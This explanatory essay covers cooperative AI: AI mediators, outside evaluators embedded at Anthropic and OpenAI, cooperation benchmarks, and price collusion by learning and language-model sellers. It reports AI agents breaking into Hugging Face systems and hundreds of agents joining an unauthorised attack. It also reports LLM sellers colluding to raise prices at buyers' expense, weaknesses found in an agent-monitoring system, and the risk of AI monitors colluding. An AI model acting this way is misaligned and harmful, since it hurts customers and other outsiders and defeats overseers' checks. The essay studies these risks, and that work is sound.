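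He finds a proposal from Carl Shulman, another of Wiblin's guests, the most compelling. Two rival AIs would build a third one together, each checking at every stage that it had no backdoor and no bias towards the other side, and both sides would then hand over decisions to it. A hidden backdoor can defeat this kind of checking, but it is probably easier to check a system you are helping to build than a finished one that your rival made alone. A commitment this strong is also dangerous if it can't be undone, since the parties may have misjudged what they wanted.

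### Mediators

A mediator can help without taking over anyone's decisions. Dafoe suggests a trusted mediator, with which each side might have to prove what it says about its goals and fallback options. Wiblin points out that a software mediator's record can be unusually informative, because exactly the same model that decided the old cases will decide the new one.

Proof of what each side claims matters as much as the mediator's fairness, because a fair mediator that believes whatever it is told can reproduce the haggling it was supposed to replace. In the lawsuit with even odds, the claimant expects to gain 40 at trial and the defendant expects to lose 60, so a mediator who splits the difference would propose 50. If the claimant pretends to expect 50, the proposal rises to 55. If the defendant also pretends to expect a loss of only 45, the mediator will see no room for a deal and send them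 both to court.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, mediates between people with different opinions and is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A language model summarises what a group of people think about a policy question, then drafts a detailed statement that they might all support. Dafoe says the machine found common ground better than the people the researchers hired to do the same job, but he works for Google DeepMind, so his assessment is not independent.

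*AI for Human Cooperation*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, an online system that maps opinion in large, varied groups. The Habermas Machine generates new proposals meant to win wide agreement and leave the group less divided.

Finding words that everyone accepts helps when people have misunderstood each other or haven't noticed how much they agree on, but it helps much less when they have to share out costs. Everyone in a town can sign a statement supporting "fair" parking charges without agreeing on who will pay them or committing to do anything. Whoever drafts the statement also decides which differences to play down, so people would need to trust the machine to handle minority views well, as well as to reach agreement.

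### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI compete to build the most capable models. If both would prefer a slower race but neither wants to slow down alone, they are in a social dilemma. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is understandable for a company that expects its rivals to keep developing, but it also shows that a voluntary pledge does little to bind the organisation that makes it.

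On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the first step in his plan was to embed independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match it, including by giving evaluators access like an employee's.

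Embedded evaluators work somewhat like the sealed box. They see secrets that a company would never show a rival, while the public sees mainly their conclusions. If two companies later agreed to slow down, each could learn from the evaluators' reports whether the other was keeping the agreement. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect.

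The terms on which companies embed evaluators matter. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after the pledges. The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the companies, and to disclose how much access they had.

Both companies were initially reluctant. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier report that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

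Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
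|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
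| **Publishing** | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. That right is valuable because readers can discount a report if they know what the evaluators couldn't see.

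Other evaluators work under narrower terms at both companies. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish. At OpenAI, Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

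OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would also be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others reached similar conclusions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors good choices, but he too says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

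### Was it reciprocity?

On the most favourable reading, Anthropic took some risk by making the first offer, and OpenAI partly reciprocated. METR could publish a damaging finding or leak a secret, but Anthropic limited this risk by withholding its model architecture and giving only one evaluator full access. Anthropic may also have expected better publicity or goodwill from governments, whether or not anyone followed. If so, embedding evaluators was good business and didn't require Anthropic to be willing to take a loss. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its payoffs well enough to tell.

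OpenAI's response is also hard to interpret, because the company had other reasons to act. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord focused on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California sued OpenAI over safety in the same week that OpenAI named its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

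Suppose you initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be reciprocating or only responding to this pressure. If it had a 90% chance of bringing in evaluators in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, learning that it had brought them in would raise your probability that it was reciprocating from 50% to only about 56%.

The dates are better evidence. Altman made his pledge on the day of Anthropic's announcement and more than two weeks before the accord, so he was probably replying to Anthropic. The November programme looks more like a response to the accord. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the work supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention Altman's pledge there.

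Both companies had already started working with outside evaluators. METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report in May, four months before the pledges. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR published the results on 22 October, before OpenAI announced its programme, and said the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an industry standards body in July. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that talks about it were already under way when Amodei spoke.

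Anthropic's move seems to have prompted a quick promise from OpenAI, but outside pressure and an existing trend probably did more to turn that promise into a narrower programme. This does not show whether either company would slow down if the other did, which would cost far more than providing a few desks and laptops.

The two explanations will soon be harder to tell apart. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Once every signatory has an auditor, having one won't be evidence of reciprocity. It would be better evidence if OpenAI gave METR the access that Altman promised, because that goes beyond what the accord seems to require.

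## How cooperative intelligence is measured

A company choosing a machine to negotiate for it wants to know how well the machine cooperates. The simplest test is self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, but this doesn't reveal most of what the company needs to know. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 90% chance of another round, constant cooperation, tit for tat and grim trigger all earn 30 against their own copies. Against a constant defector, constant cooperation earns nothing and the other two earn 9. After a single accidental defection, grim trigger never cooperates again.

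Copies also share conventions. The simulated drivers that learned to keep left did well with their training partners but worse with drivers that kept right.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, showed how misleading self-play can be with recent language models. They used the €120 game from the climate experiments, with units instead of euros. The group does best to contribute exactly 120 units, or 20 each, when the risk of losing everything after a failure is above 50%, and nothing when it is below 50%. Six copies of each model played together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty.

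| | Groups that reached 120 | Share of the best possible payoff lost | Average payment per player at zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 98% | 26% | 20.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 21% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 70% | 25% | 0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 2% | 57% | 18.0 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 100% | 80% | 37.4 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, so their success rates were equal. But Grok's players kept paying long after the group was safe and lost most of their money. Gemini's players nearly always paid 2 per round regardless of the risk, which is the right amount only when the risk is high. Qwen's players paid 2 for nine rounds and then mostly nothing in the tenth, so almost every group narrowly missed the target.

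Tests with unfamiliar partners revealed more. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players, who either all paid nothing or all paid the maximum every time. In both cases the model's own payments couldn't affect the result, so its best choice was to keep its money, but no model did. Some early payments were reasonable as a way to test the partners, since the models hadn't been told that the other players followed a script. But Qwen and Grok kept paying after the outcome was settled, and Grok paid an average of 16 units after the pool had reached its target.

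In mixed groups, one player could make the whole group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini players never missed it, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group missed it in 19 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok players coped better with the same replacement because they contributed more than they needed to. Testing each model only with its own copies would have made Gemini look like the more reliable partner.

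### Separating the rules from the co-players

Researchers build each test scenario from two parts so that they can vary the rules and the co-players independently. The substrate is the environment and its rules, which determine what players can see and do and what their actions lead to. The background population is the set of co-players the agent meets there.

Melting Pot, a set of tests with this design, came before the contest for language models that Smith and colleagues describe. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presented about 85 scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. The developers trained many of the background players the same way, so they did not have to design each one by hand.

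A public contest used these tests in 2023. It examined how well agents could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners in unforeseen situations, according to Trivedi, Khan and colleagues in *Melting Pot Contest*. Each entrant's score was based on the average payoff of its own agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the organisers rescaled this payoff so that the worst of a set of earlier agents would score 0 and the best would score 1. If those two earned 10 and 50, an entrant whose agents averaged 40 would score 0.75.

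A score above 1 therefore shows progress over earlier agents, but not how much better an agent could have done. The score also leaves out how well the background players do, so an entrant could raise it by making them worse off unless the scenario made that impossible.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same plan to agents that talk. Players describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. Smith and colleagues, who published the results in December 2025, used five environments and recorded in advance which abilities they expected each one to require.

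| | Situation | Abilities it should require |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Contestants talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| **Pub Coordination** | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and one may unexpectedly be shut | Persuasion, coordination, handling hidden information and social networks |
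| **Haggling** | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labour Collective Action** | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wage | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| **State Formation** | Elders of two villages negotiate a defence pact and have to win over their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, but the organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. In some, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether they would keep cooperating when a few other players didn't. In others, a single copy joined a group of other players and had to work out their conventions.

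The majority test is still partly self-play, and some entrants designed their agents with this in mind. One team gave its agent a way to detect its own clones and cooperate with them, and another designed an agent to look for potential colluders and adjust its strategy, but neither agent finished near the top.

A language model turned each outcome into points for the agent. The points measured how well the agent itself did, on the assumption that agents could do well in these environments only by cooperating. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), agents averaged 0.426. They scored close to 0.9 in one scenario and below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline.

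Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion. The worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, for example by pressuring a worker who keeps earning while the others strike. These diagnoses are tentative because four of the five environments required persuasion, and low scores may reflect other difficulties in those environments.

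An agent's rank also depended heavily on which other agents it played. An agent called MegaMind came first in the main stage but last in the final, where the top five played each other and the baseline. The winner of the final had come fourth in the main stage. It was designed to look for common ground among the other agents while still pursuing its own profit. The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, a system from chess that converts wins and losses between pairs into a single number. Under other ways of combining the main-stage results, the winner of the final would have placed anywhere from second to thirteenth in that stage.

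All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. Many complained that the model's actions did not match what it said. The average of 0.426 therefore describes a small, older model and should not be quoted as a measure of what language models can do now. Some participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that their agents had adapted too closely to those scenarios.

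### Coding agents that share a goal

Stronger models had trouble even without a conflict of interest. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if their changes fitted together and both features worked.

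When two agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had to add one feature, they succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that had to add both. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate was 69% for two agents, 47% for three and 30% for four. Some of this drop is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work, but that alone would lower the rates only to about 57% for three agents and 47% for four.

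Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These messages made their edits less likely to conflict, especially when one agent sent a plan at the very start, but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication itself broke down, for instance when an agent didn't answer a direct question. An agent gains nothing by breaking a promise here, so doing so is not a defection. Separate workspaces probably account for some of the failures, because neither agent could check the other's claims. Human programmers would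 also find that awkward.

CooperBench tests understanding, communication and reliability among teammates. It does not test whether an agent can reach a deal with someone who wants a different result, so the skills it measures would be necessary for many kinds of cooperation but not sufficient for bargaining. The models it tested all date from 2025.

### Newer models when interests conflict

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simulation of a shared resource such as a fishing lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100. The game lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 and the lake collapses.

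If five agents each take 10 units a month, they leave 50 in the lake. The stock then grows back to 100, so they can catch 600 units over the year. If each takes 12 instead, the stock recovers only to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second. The third month's catch empties the lake, and the group catches only 160 units in total. Each agent still has a short-term reason to take a little more than its share.

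In the original GovSim study, only a small fraction of models kept the shared resource going, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Most failures happened because the models did not think through the long-term effects of their catch. Newer studies often still test older models. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and others of its generation. GovSim has therefore produced less evidence about the newest models than one might expect from its popularity.

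*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) describes a version in which five agents govern themselves by discussing rules for the fishery, writing them as short programs and voting on them. In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but almost never passed them. This is hard to call a lack of skill, since they had found the solution. They also voiced ethical concerns throughout, and the researchers could shift the agents' willingness to make sacrifices.

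*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of models. Twenty-five models played 38 well-known games against each other and against fixed strategies. Their coordination scores were similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time. A model's cooperation rate was easier to predict from the company that made it than from its size or reasoning ability.

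In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, always defected.

*CoopEval* (2026) found much less cooperation. In all four of its social dilemmas, modern models mostly defected, with or without reasoning, unless the researchers added a mechanism to support cooperation. Repetition is the most likely explanation for the difference. Affonso's models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, in which cooperating can benefit a player, whereas *CoopEval*'s baseline did not include repeated play.

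The number of earlier rounds a model is shown can change how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when shown one earlier round, and 25% when shown 80. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated every time, regardless of how many rounds it was shown. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

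### What the scores measure

A cooperation rate measures a model's tendency to cooperate rather than its skill, and a higher rate isn't always better. Suppose two models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The first cooperates in every round, while the second cooperates in nine and defects in the last. If each earns 3 points when both cooperate, and a defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0, the first model finishes with 27 points and the second with 31. The second looks less cooperative but has served its user better, at least if the two never meet again. Affonso found that models which cooperated often did not demand less in bargaining, so cooperation and bargaining need separate tests.

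Telling an agent its goal helps to separate what it can work out from what it is trying to achieve. Huynh and colleagues repeated the zero-risk game after telling each player that only its own payoff mattered. Claude Haiku's average payment fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, so these models could work out that paying was pointless once the goal was stated. Grok still paid 36.7. It may have been unable to work this out, or it may have ignored the instruction. Poor arithmetic might also explain some of its payments after the target was met, because the players had to add up the pool themselves.

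Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly say whether paying or keeping the money had the higher average payoff, and they changed their answer as the risk changed, but they still paid about the same at a 10% risk as at 90%. Extreme risk aversion could justify paying to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but it can't justify paying when there is no risk.

In Concordia's strike scenario, the designers count striking as the cooperative choice, though it costs the boss money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. If a strike brings the workers 50 and costs the boss 20, total welfare rises, but the strike fails Smith and colleagues' standard of mutual gain because the boss loses. It could meet that standard if the boss didn't count as one of the parties, but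 whether to count the boss is a judgement about labour relations that a test score can't settle.

Whether a group reaches a target can be just as arbitrary a measure. At a 10% risk, a group in Huynh's game that pays the full 120 usually counts as a success, yet each player keeps 20 instead of the average of 36 they would keep if nobody paid. It is safer to report both how often the parties cooperated and what each one gained. GovSim does some of this by recording the total catch, how unequally the agents shared it and how long the resource lasted.

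**Familiar games.** Language models' training data includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model that recognises the game may repeat a textbook answer. Affonso replaced the names of the options with random letters but kept Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Huynh's standard instructions named the game. Replacing the name and the moral language with neutral wording made little difference to most models' average payments, so the label probably did not make them pay, though they could still have recognised the rules.

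Changing a game's incentives is a better check than changing its wording. A model that only repeats the usual answer to the climate game will contribute about its fair share even when the risk is zero, as Claude, Gemini and Qwen did. Concordia's hidden scenarios changed the time, place and number of players but used the same five environments as the practice ones, so they were new to the agents but not new kinds of problem. Any test that stays public for years is also weaker because later models may have trained on descriptions of it.

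### Does cooperative skill come with general capability?

In his interview with Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin doubts that cooperation needs special attention. He argues that an agent that can't cooperate will be bad at many of the jobs people want it for, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that. He also asks why machines at least as insightful as people wouldn't work out how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people try to.

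Dafoe agrees that some skill will arrive this way, but he wants it to arrive earlier relative to machines' other capabilities. He makes the same case for safety research, which he compares to getting seat belts sooner. He is more doubtful about the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which, if true, would let people focus on making machines safe and loyal and leave the world's coordination problems to them. He thinks machines may not become that skilled, or may even cooperate less well with each other than people do. For example, two bargaining democracies can read each other's newspapers, but two machines may have no similar source of information about each other. Dafoe has an interest in the answer because he co-founded the charity that funds much of this research, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

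CooperBench is the strongest evidence for Dafoe's position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the best coding models of their time, succeeded only about half as often when they had to work with a partner that shared their goal. The success rates of the weaker Qwen models fell less, but only because those models seldom succeeded alone. So the results show that cooperative skill can lag behind technical skill, but not that technical skill hinders cooperation.

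GovSim offers some support to Wiblin, because if most of the early failures came from poor reasoning about the future, better reasoning should prevent many of them. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. The second finding matters more here because missing a gain available without sacrifice is a mistake, unlike reasoned defection in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

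Trends in cooperation rates don't settle the dispute, because they reflect models' propensity to cooperate. The rate among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% to 57% over a similar period. Both companies' models were becoming more capable. Affonso concludes that training determines these dispositions and that nobody can infer them from capability tests. That is a reason to measure dispositions separately from capability, but it doesn't show whether the models were getting better at finding deals.

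A direct test would put successive models through the same hidden scenarios, with the same co-players and a stated goal, and compare how much they improve there with how much they improve on solo tasks. Concordia used one model, and CooperBench's five models came out within months of each other, so neither can show a trend. For now, Dafoe's claim that cooperative skill may come late is well supported, at least for teamwork. There is little evidence for the super-cooperative hypothesis, though it concerns machines far more capable than any in these tests.

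Commercial pressure is also likely to favour some cooperative skills over others. A company will pay for an agent that gets good prices or works well in a team of coders, because the company keeps the benefit. It has much less reason to pay for one that confronts a free-rider, since everyone else shares the benefit of that agent's effort. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is a public good, and failing to do it was the main weakness of the worst agents in the Concordia contest.

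## When skill at cooperation does harm

Two bakers in a small town each choose whether to keep bread prices high or undercut the other. If both keep prices high, each earns 3, and if both undercut, each earns 1. They are in the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the strangers who swap goods by post, and they can escape it by learning to trust each other. But the extra 4 they then earn between them comes from their customers, and the higher prices leave some people without bread.

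A mutual gain only has to benefit the parties involved, so cooperative intelligence includes the skill of running a cartel. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2020 agenda and warned that the abilities people need for cooperation can also help them threaten and deceive.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Seller ratings make it safer to trade with strangers, including for criminals on hidden online markets. Dafoe and colleagues also mention bidders who collude in auctions, students who share answers in exams, and groups that work together to take wealth from the rest of society instead of producing more. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin attributes much of the Mafia's strength to cooperation. Its members can rely on one another without courts because they have strict social codes and screen recruits carefully.

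Outsiders who can't bargain at all have the least protection. Wiblin's example is farm animals, whose suffering might outweigh everything people have gained from industrial growth. Dafoe sees this as a possible warning for humans. If machines cooperate much better with each other than with people, they may leave people out of both trade and decisions.

### Promises and threats

Coercion means getting something from someone through threats or force. It often depends on commitment, just as cooperation does.

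Suppose two traders have completed a swap that leaves each with a payoff of 3. The first trader then demands a payment of 2, threatening to wreck the second's stock if refused. Wrecking it would reduce the second trader's payoff to 0 and the first's to 2. The second trader can safely refuse, because the threat isn't believable when carrying it out after a refusal would only leave the first trader worse off.

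Now suppose the first trader has a program that carries out any instruction automatically and that nobody can stop. The program makes promises believable, such as "Send my goods if the other trader sends theirs", but it also makes threats believable, such as "Wreck the stock unless the other trader pays". The second trader would end up with 1 after paying and 0 after refusing, so they pay, and the first trader ends up with 5.

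The second trader may have a similar program and have already told it never to pay. A first trader who knows this has no reason to make the threat. But if the first trader finds out only after starting their own program, the two end up with 2 and 0.

Threats can also support cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a legal contract works because each side can be punished for breaking it. Both sides accept that risk voluntarily, whereas the second trader never agreed to the threat.

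### Knowing whom to exploit

An agent that understands its co-players can use that understanding to exploit them as well as to find good deals. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that knows its co-player always cooperates does best by defecting in every round, which gives the cooperator the lowest possible payoff.

Skill in communication can be misused in the same way. To cooperate when interests conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others accept as honest and to notice when others are lying, but a good liar needs both abilities too. A lawyer who knows what evidence would convince the other side can use that knowledge to present a strong case or to fabricate evidence.

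Dafoe and colleagues base this argument on what each task requires, and did not measure how far training in one improves the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded work in 2025–2026 by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities. She also plans to model the risks at different levels of capability. The Foundation's announcement includes no findings.

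### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Price collusion is the best-studied of these harms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that used learning programs to set their prices. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given both firms' prices in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on. The programs couldn't exchange messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

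Calvano and colleagues measured collusion on a scale where 0% is the profit firms earn under ordinary competition and 100% is what they would earn if a monopolist set all the prices. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and average scores ranged from 70% to 90%. In the version they studied most closely, with 1,000 sessions for each market size, two firms scored 85%, three scored 64% and four scored 56%.

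To check whether the high prices simply meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't punish a cut, learned to price almost competitively.

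These pricing programs retaliate and then forgive, much like a generous form of tit for tat. The same behaviour helps neighbours maintain a shared fund, but here it prevents price cuts that customers would welcome.

The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the delay makes it doubtful that firms would train such programs from scratch in a real market.

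There is some evidence from real markets, though. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That pattern fits collusion better than it fits more efficient pricing by each station.

### Sellers built on language models

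Language models don't need such long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself but not for the other agent. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to undermine profitability, and the second told it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first instruction led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

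The agents' notes suggested a goal of avoiding price wars. To test whether this goal affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should weaken collusion, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

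In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first instruction. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 therefore still colluded, but less successfully than GPT-4.

When sellers cooperate to raise prices, buyers lose more than sellers gain, so the combined welfare of buyers and sellers falls. By the usual formula for buyers' benefit in this kind of market, buyers lose about 1.7 times as much as sellers gain when the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

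Real competitors may use different models, so Lee tested markets with four sellers and models from four companies. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time. A seller could raise its profit by about 70% by cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs, so the incentive to undercut was strong. On Calvano's scale, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and four of DeepSeek Flash 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 Nano gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

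Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. High prices are a public good for the sellers, and the seller that does most to maintain them can gain less than those that follow.

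Claude Haiku 4.5 also reached the target reliably in Huynh's climate game. The two games differ too much to show that the model used the same skill in both. But a buyer who chose a model for its high cooperation score could get one that also keeps prices high.

Sellers can collude without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of each of two products to supply and ended up dividing the market between them. Lee explains that each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply.

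### What competition law covers

Authorities have little difficulty dealing with people who agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon's UK site who programmed their software to undercut everyone except each other. When the software failed, their employees complained to each other by email, and the emails gave the authority evidence of the agreement.

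Cases are harder when competitors send confidential data to the same pricing service without talking to each other. RealPage sells software that many large American landlords use to set rents. *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a November 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department barred the company from using real-time, detailed pricing data. The department has since warned that firms may face criminal charges if they share data with such a service on the understanding that it will help set their competitors' prices. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a federal court has allowed a group of state attorneys general to continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

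On 29 July 2026, a US appeals court revived a similar claim by guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City. The Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) says the hotels allegedly gave private data to a shared pricing program and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court found only that the claim was plausible, not that the hotels had colluded. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* notes that courts have differed on such cases, but have generally been more receptive when competitors pooled confidential data than when they used public information.

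The sellers in the language-model experiments would be harder still to prosecute, because they made no agreement, shared no secrets and only reacted to prices that anyone could see. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 may go further than older rules. Mondaq's *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools* says the law bans "common pricing algorithms", defined as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Read literally, that definition might cover two shops that both use GPT-5.2 to respond to each other's prices, but it would be harder to apply if the shops used models from different companies.

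### Collusion among machines that check each other

Some AI safety methods use one system to watch another, or have several systems vote so that no single one can do much harm. These methods fail if the systems collude. Dafoe thinks this is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of making machines better at cooperating. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents under test had joined an unauthorised attack the month before.

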